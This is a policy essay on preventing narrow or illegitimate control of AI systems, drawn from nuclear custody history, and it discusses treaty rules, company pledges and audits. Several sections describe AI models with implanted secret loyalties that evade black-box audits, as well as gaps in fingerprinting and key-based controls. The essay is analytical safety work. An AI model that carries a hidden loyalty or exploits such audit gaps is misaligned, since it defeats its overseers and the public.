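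Suppose a president and a general each have a 95 percent chance of surviving a surprise attack and a 1 percent chance of wanting to misuse the weapons. If either can fire them alone, the state can strike back 99.75 percent of the time, but the risk of misuse is about 2 percent. If both must agree, that risk falls to 1 in 10,000, but the state can strike back only about 90 percent of the time. The 1 in 10,000 risk would be higher if the two were plotting together.

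In the 1950s, the United States let its air defence commanders fire nuclear weapons without the president's specific approval. In 1960 a congressional committee found that the only protection against theft of American nuclear weapons in Europe was one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. British submarine commanders could still launch their missiles without an outside signal when Sokolski and Tertrais published their work. These governments probably feared a Soviet attack more than their own officers. Rulers who worry about coups have good reason to give more weight to the danger from their officers.

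### Algeria, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals began a coup in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Scientists and soldiers were preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara. General Maurice Challe, who led the coup, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe told him, "Refrain from detonating your little bomb, keep it for us". The government in Paris ordered Thiry to go ahead with the test as soon as he could.

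Thiry hesitated for about a day. The general commanding French forces in the Sahara had joined the rebels, and some of the troops at Reggan sympathised with them. The head of the base kept its armoured units out in the desert, on the pretext of an exercise. By one account, the engineers sent an empty convoy under heavy guard to the test tower, while one of them drove the bomb's core there in a small Citroën. Thiry's team set off the bomb at 6:05 on 25 April, in bad weather. The generals in Algiers had given up four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew. According to a classified French report, the yield was between 0.7 and 1.2 kilotons, against a planned 6 to 18.

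A 1968 article claimed that France exploded the device to keep it from the rebels. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins later decided it was untrue. Bruno Tertrais, who wrote the chapter on Algeria, thinks both are wrong. The engineers had postponed the test to 1 May because the device wasn't ready, but it took place sooner, almost certainly for political reasons. Tertrais argues that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show the rebels and the world that he was still in charge, since a president who feared losing the bomb would have had it destroyed at once. Thiry, though, probably did worry about losing it.

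The rebels could hardly have used the device as a weapon, because it was not designed to be moved and fired elsewhere, and the machinery for assembling it was in the test tower. Tertrais thinks they would have used it to bargain with Paris or to prove that they controlled the Sahara. Algeria is therefore a poor example of a "nuclear coup", but it shows what can happen when two chains of command have authority over the same base. Thiry answered to Paris for the test, but the Sahara command was in charge of defending the base, and for a day he could plausibly have obeyed either.

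### China, 1966 to 1969

Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, calling on young radicals, the Red Guards, to attack his opponents in the party. By September the engineers at China's main nuclear weapons factory, in Qinghai province, had split into rival factions. In January 1967 Mao's nephew led a group from a military institute in an attempt to occupy nuclear facilities by force. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, had them intercepted. The military commander in Xinjiang, Wang Enmao, threatened to seize the test site at Lop Nor unless Mao restrained the Red Guards.

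On 23 February, troops in Qinghai's capital killed 169 civilians when they stormed a newspaper office that radicals had occupied. On 5 March Premier Zhou Enlai authorised martial law in the province and put the army in charge of the weapons factory. Three months later, conditions were calm enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb.

Mark Stokes, who tells this story in Sokolski and Tertrais, had limited records. The book gives two dates for Wang's threat, about December 1966 and February 1967. Observers also disagree about whether the new missile force had permission for a test in October 1966, when it fired a live nuclear warhead over populated areas. Nie later called the launch a "somewhat risky assignment", which suggests that the force was following orders.

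China's leaders then moved towards very assertive control. By 1969 the army had begun moving its central store of warheads to Shaanxi, where it now keeps them in tunnels deep in the mountains. A separate organisation, 22 Base, guarded the warheads, and until 1979 the missile force that would have fired them had no control over them in peacetime. After that, the army still managed the warheads separately from the missile units. Under the party's command of the army, the custodians ultimately answer to the Central Military Commission, not the General Staff.

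Stokes thinks the Cultural Revolution shaped this system, but he also mentions fear of a Soviet attack and a 1958 survey of storage sites, so the chaos may not have been the main reason for the move. Central storage makes the warheads more vulnerable to a first strike, and in a crisis the army has to carry them to distant missile bases by road and rail. China's leaders accepted some extra danger from abroad in return for tighter control at home, which is fairly strong evidence that they took the danger at home seriously.

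### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea, two days before he was due to sign a treaty giving the Soviet republics more autonomy. The KGB, the security service, cut his communications and those of the officers who looked after his "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for authorising a nuclear strike.

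Tsypkin (2004) translates the officers' testimony in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*. The senior officer on duty asked General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, about the lost connection. Varennikov replied that this was how it should be and that the president knew. The next day the General Staff ordered the officers back to Moscow, and they flew there with the terminal, whose memory had been erased. According to The Moscow Times, Gorbachev's connection was restored only after he returned to Moscow in the early hours of 22 August.

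The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, also had briefcases. Yazov was one of the plotters. Tsypkin describes Moiseev as another supporter of the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) withdrew the same statement within a day because nobody had established that it was true.

Specialists disagree about what these two briefcases could do. Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the Soviet chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, argues that the briefcases gained full powers once the president's terminal had been out of contact long enough. The plotters could then have raised the alert level and, if the warning system had detected an attack, ordered a nuclear response. Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow deactivated both briefcases, and that the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block any orders from the plotters. The colonel in charge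 of the system testified that it couldn't work without the president's terminal, but the head of the Soviet military-industrial commission said the General Staff could have retaliated without the president.

Both accounts may be partly right, because raising the alert and authorising a launch are different acts. Sokov cites a submarine commander who recalled that all the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert on 19 August. An air force navigator said that crews at a base near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft for the first time he could remember. The head of the air force openly opposed the coup, so if the navigator's memory is accurate, an order from above had bypassed the air force's own commander. Two recollections are thin evidence for what happened across a huge arsenal, but an ordinary military order might have been enough to put forces on alert, even with every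 briefcase switched off.

The plotters cut Gorbachev off without having to break any codes. Tsypkin concludes that the weakness was political rather than technical. The KGB controlled the president's telephones and guards, and the officers with the nuclear briefcase, like their superiors in Moscow, deferred to the KGB out of long habit.

Soviet leaders then denied that anything had gone wrong. The foreign minister told reporters on 21 August that the command structure had not changed "in any way", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991). On 2 September the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he was sure he had kept control of the weapons during the coup, and Gorbachev replied, "Absolutely." This did not reassure Nunn, according to the National Security Archive (2021), which published the Russian record of the meeting. Foreign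 governments could expect similar denials from a state that had lost control of its AI systems.

### Helping a rival lock its weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the code. If the central authorities keep the code, a soldier who seizes the weapon can't use it, and power over the weapon belongs to whoever has the code.

The United States first wanted these locks because it was worried about the nuclear weapons it had spread among allied bases in Europe. Documents published by the National Security Archive describe fears of "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". On 6 June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those with American forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The first request to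 Congress was for $23.3 million. Members of the committee responsible supported the plan but worried about fitting the devices to every weapon before anyone had experience using them.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) states that the United States also shared the technology for locking nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, to make accidental or rogue launches less likely. The commentary gives no date and doesn't specify whether the Americans handed over designs or only explained the idea. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks publicly in a speech in December 1962. The evidence therefore supports a deliberate disclosure of the principle better than it supports a transfer of working hardware. Disclosure may have been enough, since Soviet engineers could design their own locks once they knew the approach was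 practical.

It's hard to tell how much difference the disclosure made, because Soviet leaders already had strong reasons to centralise control. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Fidel Castro urged them to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, considered Soviet safeguards "much more stringent" than those of any other nuclear power. Soviet safeguards might have been nearly as strict without American advice.

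The United States was protecting itself when it helped the Soviet Union guard against rogue officers, since one of them could have destroyed American cities. It withheld its nuclear weapon locks from Pakistan for the same reason. According to RAND, American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it trusted its control over them, which could have increased the overall danger. Circumstances mostly favoured sharing with China, but American and Chinese experts had too little history of working together.

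American leaders didn't even agree that a rival's loss of control was bad. At a meeting on 5 September 1991, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, favoured the break-up of the Soviet Union. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, saw a benefit in dividing its strategic weapons among several republics, because any attack on the United States would then be smaller. President George H. W. Bush chose to help Moscow instead. On 27 September he announced cuts to American short-range weapons, which made it easier for Gorbachev to withdraw his. Nunn, still worried by his conversation in Moscow, helped create a programme that later paid to remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

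Rivals have thus helped each other against insiders, which great powers rarely did under the rule against coups. But they helped against officers, thieves and breakaway regions. A coded lock strengthens the people at the centre, and it could not protect Gorbachev from colleagues who were already among them. The precedent supports a rule against insiders seizing AI, but it provides almost no support for limiting the ruler.

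Whether the same motive exists for AI depends on who would be harmed. If Chinese officers might use a stolen AI system to attack foreign power grids, Washington has a reason to help Beijing keep it from them. If they would use it only to take over the Politburo, some Americans might reason as Scowcroft did. Channels for such help are also weak at present. According to NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has derailed official American and Chinese work on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met near Beijing in July 2026.

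### What carries over to AI

An inventory count can reveal that a warhead has been stolen, but not that someone has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because the originals stay in place. Nuclear states have been worse at protecting files than bombs. In the 1990s a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan copied three warhead designs, and at least one of them reached Libya. Someone who steals weights still needs computers to run them, however, and running a very capable model for a whole government takes a great many. Guarding a few large sites therefore makes sense for data centres, even if it can't fully protect the weights.

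Acting early matters even more for AI than for nuclear weapons. In January 1990, nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize Soviet nuclear weapons, and Moscow began withdrawing its short-range weapons from most of the outlying republics. It had more than a year to act before the autumn of 1991, by which time Soviet officials doubted that they could still take weapons out of Ukraine or Kazakhstan against those governments' wishes. Nobody can withdraw a model once an unknown number of people have copied it, so a government has to limit access before a crisis.

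China could store its warheads under a mountain because it hoped never to use them. A ministry that runs tax audits on an AI system needs it every day, and thousands of officials will have access to it. But officials can use a system without being able to change it. A government could therefore adapt China's practice of separating the people who keep the warheads from the people who would fire them, by having one organisation run the model and another control changes to its training or instructions. This separation would be harder to maintain than the one for warheads, because engineers have to update a working AI system constantly.

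Sharing safety methods is also riskier when the technology has everyday uses. A lock on a nuclear bomb can make the bomb's owner bolder but doesn't make the bomb more powerful, whereas many AI safety techniques also improve the product. RAND gives the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which can teach it to respect freedom or to follow party ideology. A government that helped a rival make its AI reliably obedient might also help the rival's ruler, army and companies. RAND therefore considers it safer to share experience on matters such as reporting accidents than to share technical methods.

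The nuclear experience is least useful where control is hidden inside the system, because a warhead can't be secretly loyal to anyone. Thiry knew who was on the telephone, and Soviet commanders could see on television who claimed to be in charge, so they could decide whom to obey. An AI system secretly loyal to a plotter could accept every proper code until the plotter needed it, so external locks wouldn't help, and no officer would receive an order that he could refuse.

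The need for inspectors who are independent of the builders still holds, but China's experience shows how hard it is to keep them competent. According to Stokes, separating 22 Base from the nuclear industry left the army with few engineers who had ever inspected a warhead. Army analysts complained about this in 1991, and in 2006 the base began hiring senior warhead designers as consultants. An AI inspectorate would face the same choice between outsiders who don't understand the model and insiders who may have corrupted it.

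Central custody of nuclear weapons has usually meant that one person can decide to use them. Countries have tolerated this partly because the weapons are little use for governing. During a revolt in Algiers in January 1960, one of de Gaulle's ministers suggested dropping France's first bomb on the insurgents, apparently half in jest. AI is useful for everyday governing, so applying the central control that makes a nuclear arsenal safer could put AI under narrow control.

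Even with nuclear weapons, custody has affected who holds power at home. De Gaulle believed he needed a popular mandate to have sole authority over France's bombs, which was partly why he proposed direct presidential elections in 1962. In Pakistan, control of the weapons strengthened the army against civilian politicians. After the military ruler Zia ul-Haq died in 1988, the new president kept the nuclear programme's secret files from the prime minister. When the president had to resign in 1993, he gave the files to the army.

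Requiring several people to agree is still a sensible rule for AI, provided they don't belong to the same group. The Soviet Union gave its three nuclear briefcases to the president and two military men, so removing the president left the other two briefcases with the military. The Russian expert Alexei Arbatov later proposed moving the General Staff's briefcase to the prime minister, but nobody acted on it. The reforms that followed the coup took the leaders' bodyguards and telephones away from the KGB and gave them to two new agencies that reported directly to the president.

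## What a shared rule could say and how it could be checked

Anyone drafting a shared rule on AI has to decide whether it should protect rulers from their colleagues, colleagues from their rulers, or both. Putting the Soviet president's guards and telephones under his own control protected only him. Most rulers would gladly accept protection from their colleagues, but many would refuse a rule that protected their colleagues from them.

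Davidson and colleagues list eight candidate rules in *AI-Enabled Coups* but are very unsure which would work best. Five of the eight matter most for insiders. No government appears to have taken a position on any of them, so the answers in this table are inferences from how each kind of state works.

| Rule | Party-state | Monarchy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret loyalties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
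| AI follows the law | Yes, if the party has the last word on the law | Yes, if the ruler can change the law | Yes |
| Several suppliers for military AI | Probably | Hard for a small state | Yes |
| Access shared among institutions | Among party bodies | Among relatives the ruler trusts | In principle, though secrecy gets in the way |
| No one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup | Not if it binds the top leader | Not if it binds the ruler | Possibly, over a president's objections |

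### Secret loyalties

Governments can ban secret loyalties in AI systems without agreeing on who should rule, because each can name its own lawful principal, the person or body whose orders an AI system is supposed to follow. In China this would be the party leadership. In Saudi Arabia it would be the king or someone he appoints. In a democracy it would be the holders of certain offices, acting within the powers of those offices. An AI system that secretly served a general, a ruler's cousin or a company's chief executive would break the rule in all three.

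Davidson and colleagues want companies to log how their staff use AI and to review the logs for signs that someone has tampered with a model. Planting a secret loyalty in a model may not currently be illegal, so a general rule that AI must follow the law might not cover it.

A treaty that banned AI loyalty to any "unauthorised" person could hide a disagreement about who does the authorising. Members of a politburo might sign it believing that the party does, while their leader believes that he does. They would find out only when he had the army's AI altered to ignore them. Requiring each state to name in advance the person or body its AI must obey would expose the disagreement earlier, but it might also lead a state to refuse to sign.

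Intelligence agencies might object too, because a government that wants no hidden loyalties in its own AI may still want to plant some in the systems its rivals buy. A ban that covered only a state's own systems would therefore attract the most signatures. But for a Gulf monarchy that imports its AI, that ban would not cover the models it has most reason to worry about.

### Following the law

Any government could promise that its AI will follow its own national law. This would help against a mutinous officer, but it would restrain a ruler only if he couldn't rewrite the law or decide what it means. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law makes the king the final authority over the judicial, executive and regulatory branches, so he could issue a decree that makes an order lawful before he gives it.

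China's written constitution is more awkward for its leaders. It makes the National People's Congress the highest organ of state power and lets it remove both the president and the chairman of the state's Central Military Commission. The congress has never used this power against a sitting leader, but if it tried, an AI system that took the text literally would side with it. The party would probably insist that its own leadership is part of the law, and it could cite Article 1, which has included that leadership since 2018. For the same reason, the party couldn't accept another of Davidson and colleagues' rules, that government AI should not serve partisan interests.

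Democracies have courts to settle such disputes, but courts are slow. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon four months after he declared martial law, and a military AI system would have needed a ruling that night. A system could pause whenever a legislature or court objected to an order, but then either could halt the army. A rule that said only "in accordance with national law" would let every government sign without addressing these problems.

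### Several suppliers

Buying military AI from several companies makes it harder for one hidden loyalty to reach the whole army, but it also gives plotters more suppliers to target. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised. With one supplier, the chance that a plotter controls all of the army's AI is 5 percent. With three, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14 percent, while the chance that all three are falls to about 1 in 8,000.

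This makes the army much safer if the other two suppliers' systems would resist a coup. But if their designers had built them to stay out of politics, a plotter with a third of the machines might still win, as ten soldiers did in Ghana.

The figure of 1 in 8,000 also depends on the suppliers being independent. Davidson and colleagues warn that separate companies could still share a weak point if they all used one developer's AI to build their systems. Governments may define independence differently. China has enough AI companies to claim that it meets the rule, but all of them are subject to the Communist Party. A small monarchy might have to buy its second system abroad, and a foreign government could then cut off the supply. In the United States the suppliers are separate companies, but a president can drop one that refuses him.

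### Shared access and limits on the ruler

Davidson and colleagues would ideally give the public access to AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work. Where that is too dangerous, they would still share it with many people inside the company, its auditors, and the executive and legislative branches. They also want legislators from all major parties to receive information about the systems.

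A party-state has no opposition to include, but it could give the discipline inspectors, the cabinet and each member of the Politburo the same access to AI as the leader. A monarchy could give the same access to several branches of the ruling family. These people would gain a lot, since the leader could no longer get much better advice than they do. He would probably prefer a promise to share access with "relevant institutions", because he could decide which ones are relevant.

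The rule on military command goes furthest. Davidson and colleagues want no individual to control enough military AI to stage a coup. Either orders would pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or several senior officials would have to approve them, perhaps with a judge able to veto. China could claim to meet the first version already, because Xi's orders go down through the ranks. But those officers don't constrain him if he can replace anyone who objects. The second version contradicts the chairman responsibility system, which gives him the final decision.

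Kings would object for the same reason, and so would some elected leaders. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and might not accept a stricter rule for drones. A version that exempted the head of state would attract many more signatories, but it wouldn't bind the people best placed to gain narrow control. It's also hard to say how much military AI is enough for a coup. In Seoul, a few hundred obedient machines at the right building might have been enough.

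### What China and the United States have said

Xi and President Trump discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), though Xinhua's list uses the term "AI".

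They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The article records no promise on AI from Trump. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

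The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

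Both leaders were talking about machines that act on their own, and a single human being would be enough to satisfy Bessent's wording. A president who personally commanded an army of machines would comply with it, and so would a general who had stolen that army from him. A rule against narrow control would have to specify how many people must agree and protect them from dismissal if they refused.

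The two aims can conflict. Giving one commander a reliable override for every weapon puts the weapons more firmly under human control, but it narrows that control. An AI system that refused his unlawful orders would make a coup harder, but he could complain that it had escaped human control. Xi's phrase is therefore a poor starting point for a rule against narrow control, and a ruler could quote it to oppose such a rule.

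### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's wording comes closest to a rule against narrow control. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses the text in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's instruction that the model must not help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

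Governments would disagree about what counts as "illegitimate". Most democracies would use the word for Yoon's attempt to stop the National Assembly from voting. The Chinese Communist Party would not use it for Xi's command of the army, nor would the Saudi royal court use it for the king's removal of his nephew as crown prince. A treaty could borrow the word only by letting each government define it. Anthropic's constitution also covers only the company's general-access models, so it doesn't settle how a model built specially for an army would behave.

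OpenAI has made a broader promise and relies less on the model to keep it. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025) includes the principle that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used". The company also promises not to allow uses that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. The principle is stronger than Bessent's "a human being", because a lone ruler is clearly not humanity. But humanity has no office that can approve or refuse an order, so in practice someone has to act in its name.

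OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. Some of its principles are therefore promises about its own conduct. If a government used a model to rig an election, OpenAI would have to notice and stop it, whereas Anthropic wants the model itself to refuse. An autocrat would probably dislike both approaches, since either way a foreign company has decided in advance what he may do.

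OpenAI also promises transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, which would help expose a hidden loyalty. But this promise applies only to products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so an official whose ministry had built its own service on an OpenAI model couldn't rely on the promise.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord at the White House that deals more with procedure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

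Under the first layer, companies are to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The word "unintended" is a problem because a model that a chief executive had secretly made loyal to himself would be doing just what he intended. Press accounts list the risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and don't mention who controls the models.

The companies have agreed to appoint people whose jobs could be expanded to include looking for secret loyalties. They would need a safe place to report what they found. A board committee is a weak choice at a company such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.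 Such a board could help check a rogue executive but not a president who had chosen its members. The accord leaves room for later laws, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

### Who could check

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that testing a model from outside detected implanted loyalties poorly and that monitoring its training data was more reliable. An inspector allowed only to question the finished model could therefore approve a disloyal one. Davidson and colleagues recommend fuller audits that would include even the history of changes to the training code.

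Few governments would let foreigners see this much of a military system. The training data might include intelligence reports and war plans, and anyone able to search a model for hidden loyalties could also search it for weaknesses. As a compromise, auditors could question a second AI system that has read the secret files but can't reveal them. Both governments would then have to trust the second system, which might also have hidden loyalties.

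Some records are easier to share, such as a model's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from its weights. Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it. Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a fingerprint as soon as training ends, storing copies in several safe places and regularly checking that the model still matches. One of those places could be a foreign capital, out of reach of any faction at home. The method can't show whether the model was already disloyal when its makers took the fingerprint, and engineers would need a new one after every update. It also wouldn't reveal changes to the written instructions the model receives while running.

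Joint authorisation could help prevent improper changes. Suppose five officials hold keys to a model's training and instructions, and any three of them can approve a change. As in the nuclear example, each has a 95 percent chance of being available in a crisis and a 1 percent chance of wanting to misuse the system. At least three will be available 99.9 percent of the time, and the chance that three or more want to misuse the system is about 1 in 100,000. Requiring three out of five is therefore safer and more dependable than requiring a president and a general to agree.

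These odds hold only if the five decide independently. If one leader can dismiss any keyholder who refuses, the risk goes back to 1 percent, the chance that he wants to misuse the system himself. Coded locks on nuclear weapons have the same limitation.

Any system of checks depends on who may inspect whom. All three kinds of regime let the state inspect companies, and a ruler has good reason to extend these inspections to secret loyalties. All three also let some officials inspect others, but the inspectors often depend on the leader. China's military inspectors, for example, answer to a commission that Xi chairs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside American government departments. Inspections would reveal narrow control by the leader only if inspectors could examine his own systems and report to people he can't remove.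 Democracies can at least write this into law, whereas in a party-state or monarchy the leader would have to allow it.

Enforcement is easiest when someone has authority over the culprit. A general can lose his command, and a company can lose its contracts or licence. Davidson and colleagues have some hope that contracts could restrain a head of government, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War showed that a government can punish a supplier for insisting on its terms. Foreign penalties have often failed against coup governments in poor countries, and would probably have even less effect on a state with advanced AI.

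Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose, but reply that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would never plan to do so but might take an easy chance. Safeguards that a leader could remove only slowly and in public would still stop an opportunist. They would be much less useful against a leader who had already decided to stay in office for life.

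### A pledge and a suspected breach

Suppose three states sign a short pledge that leaves out anything any of them would certainly refuse. One is a party-state, one is a democracy, and one is a monarchy that rents its AI from a company in that democracy.

1. Each state will write down which office or body may direct its most capable government and military AI systems, and give the others a copy.
2. Each state will forbid anyone to make those systems secretly serve someone else.
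3. In each state, two bodies that can't dismiss each other's staff will keep separate records of every change to the systems' training and instructions.
4. A state that suspects a breach at home will tell the others within 24 hours. They will give no AI models, computing power or technical help to the people responsible.

One night in the party-state, the army's records office finds that the fingerprint of an air-defence model doesn't match the last approved version. The security ministry, which keeps the other set of records, says it has an approval on file. A clerk may have forgotten to send the army a copy, or a general may have altered the model with help from a friend in the ministry.

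Most such alarms would be false. If engineers update the system 200 times a year and misfile one update in a hundred, the two offices will disagree about twice a year for innocent reasons. If a real seizure happens once in 50 years, only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. No leader would report every alarm to a rival without investigating first, and a competent plotter might seize control before the investigation ended.

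Suppose the investigators confirm within hours that the general did it. The leader now has to tell two foreign governments that his air defences may not obey him. Telling them would invite an attack or at least humiliation, so he would probably arrest the general quietly and deny everything, much as Gorbachev did over his nuclear weapons in 1991. He would have a strong reason to tell them only if the stolen system might harm their countries. If it were attacking foreign power grids, for example, he would want the victims to know that he hadn't ordered it.

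China and the United States could use their new incident channel for a call like this. But the published wording covers "AI incidents", which might not include a model doing exactly what a general told it to do.

The democracy's spies might discover the breach first. To warn the leader, their government would have to reveal that it can see into his military networks. He might also suspect a trick, because a false warning would be an easy way to make him purge a loyal general. If he rejected the warning as interference in internal affairs, the pledge would give the democracy no way to insist.

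The general might then call the democracy himself and offer better terms on trade or a disputed border. The fourth promise forbids giving him AI or technical help, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help the leader. Some officials would argue for waiting to see who wins, as some of President Bush's advisers saw advantages in a divided Soviet Union. They could say they weren't yet sure a breach had occurred, and so wait without openly breaking the pledge.

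If the leader had altered the model to ignore the Politburo, the pledge would do very little to protect his colleagues. The document they filed abroad might name him as the person directing the system. Even if it named the Politburo, a member would have to report him to a foreign government, which most states would treat as treason.

The monarchy has a better chance of getting help. Suppose a prince closes his relatives' accounts and has the government's AI agents take orders only from him. The supplier's records are in the democracy, where he can't erase them. The king can ask the democracy's government to have the company undo the change, and in June 2026 Washington showed that it can make an AI company act within hours. This would work well while the king was alive and able to ask. But the pledge would name his office and not his successor, so if he had just died and two princes claimed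 the throne, the democracy might restore access to whichever prince it preferred. To prevent that, the monarchy could also write down who controls access until the family has settled the succession.

In the democracy, the suspect might be a president who moves every government model under his own office. Opposition legislators call this a breach, and he replies that the pledge names his office. The party-state and the monarchy don't want to judge him, and few voters would listen if they did, so the dispute goes to the country's own courts.

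The third promise could do some good in all three countries even if no government ever made the call. An official who asked to see the other office's records could tell a general, or a president's staff, that he was carrying out an international commitment, which is much safer than saying he suspects a coup.
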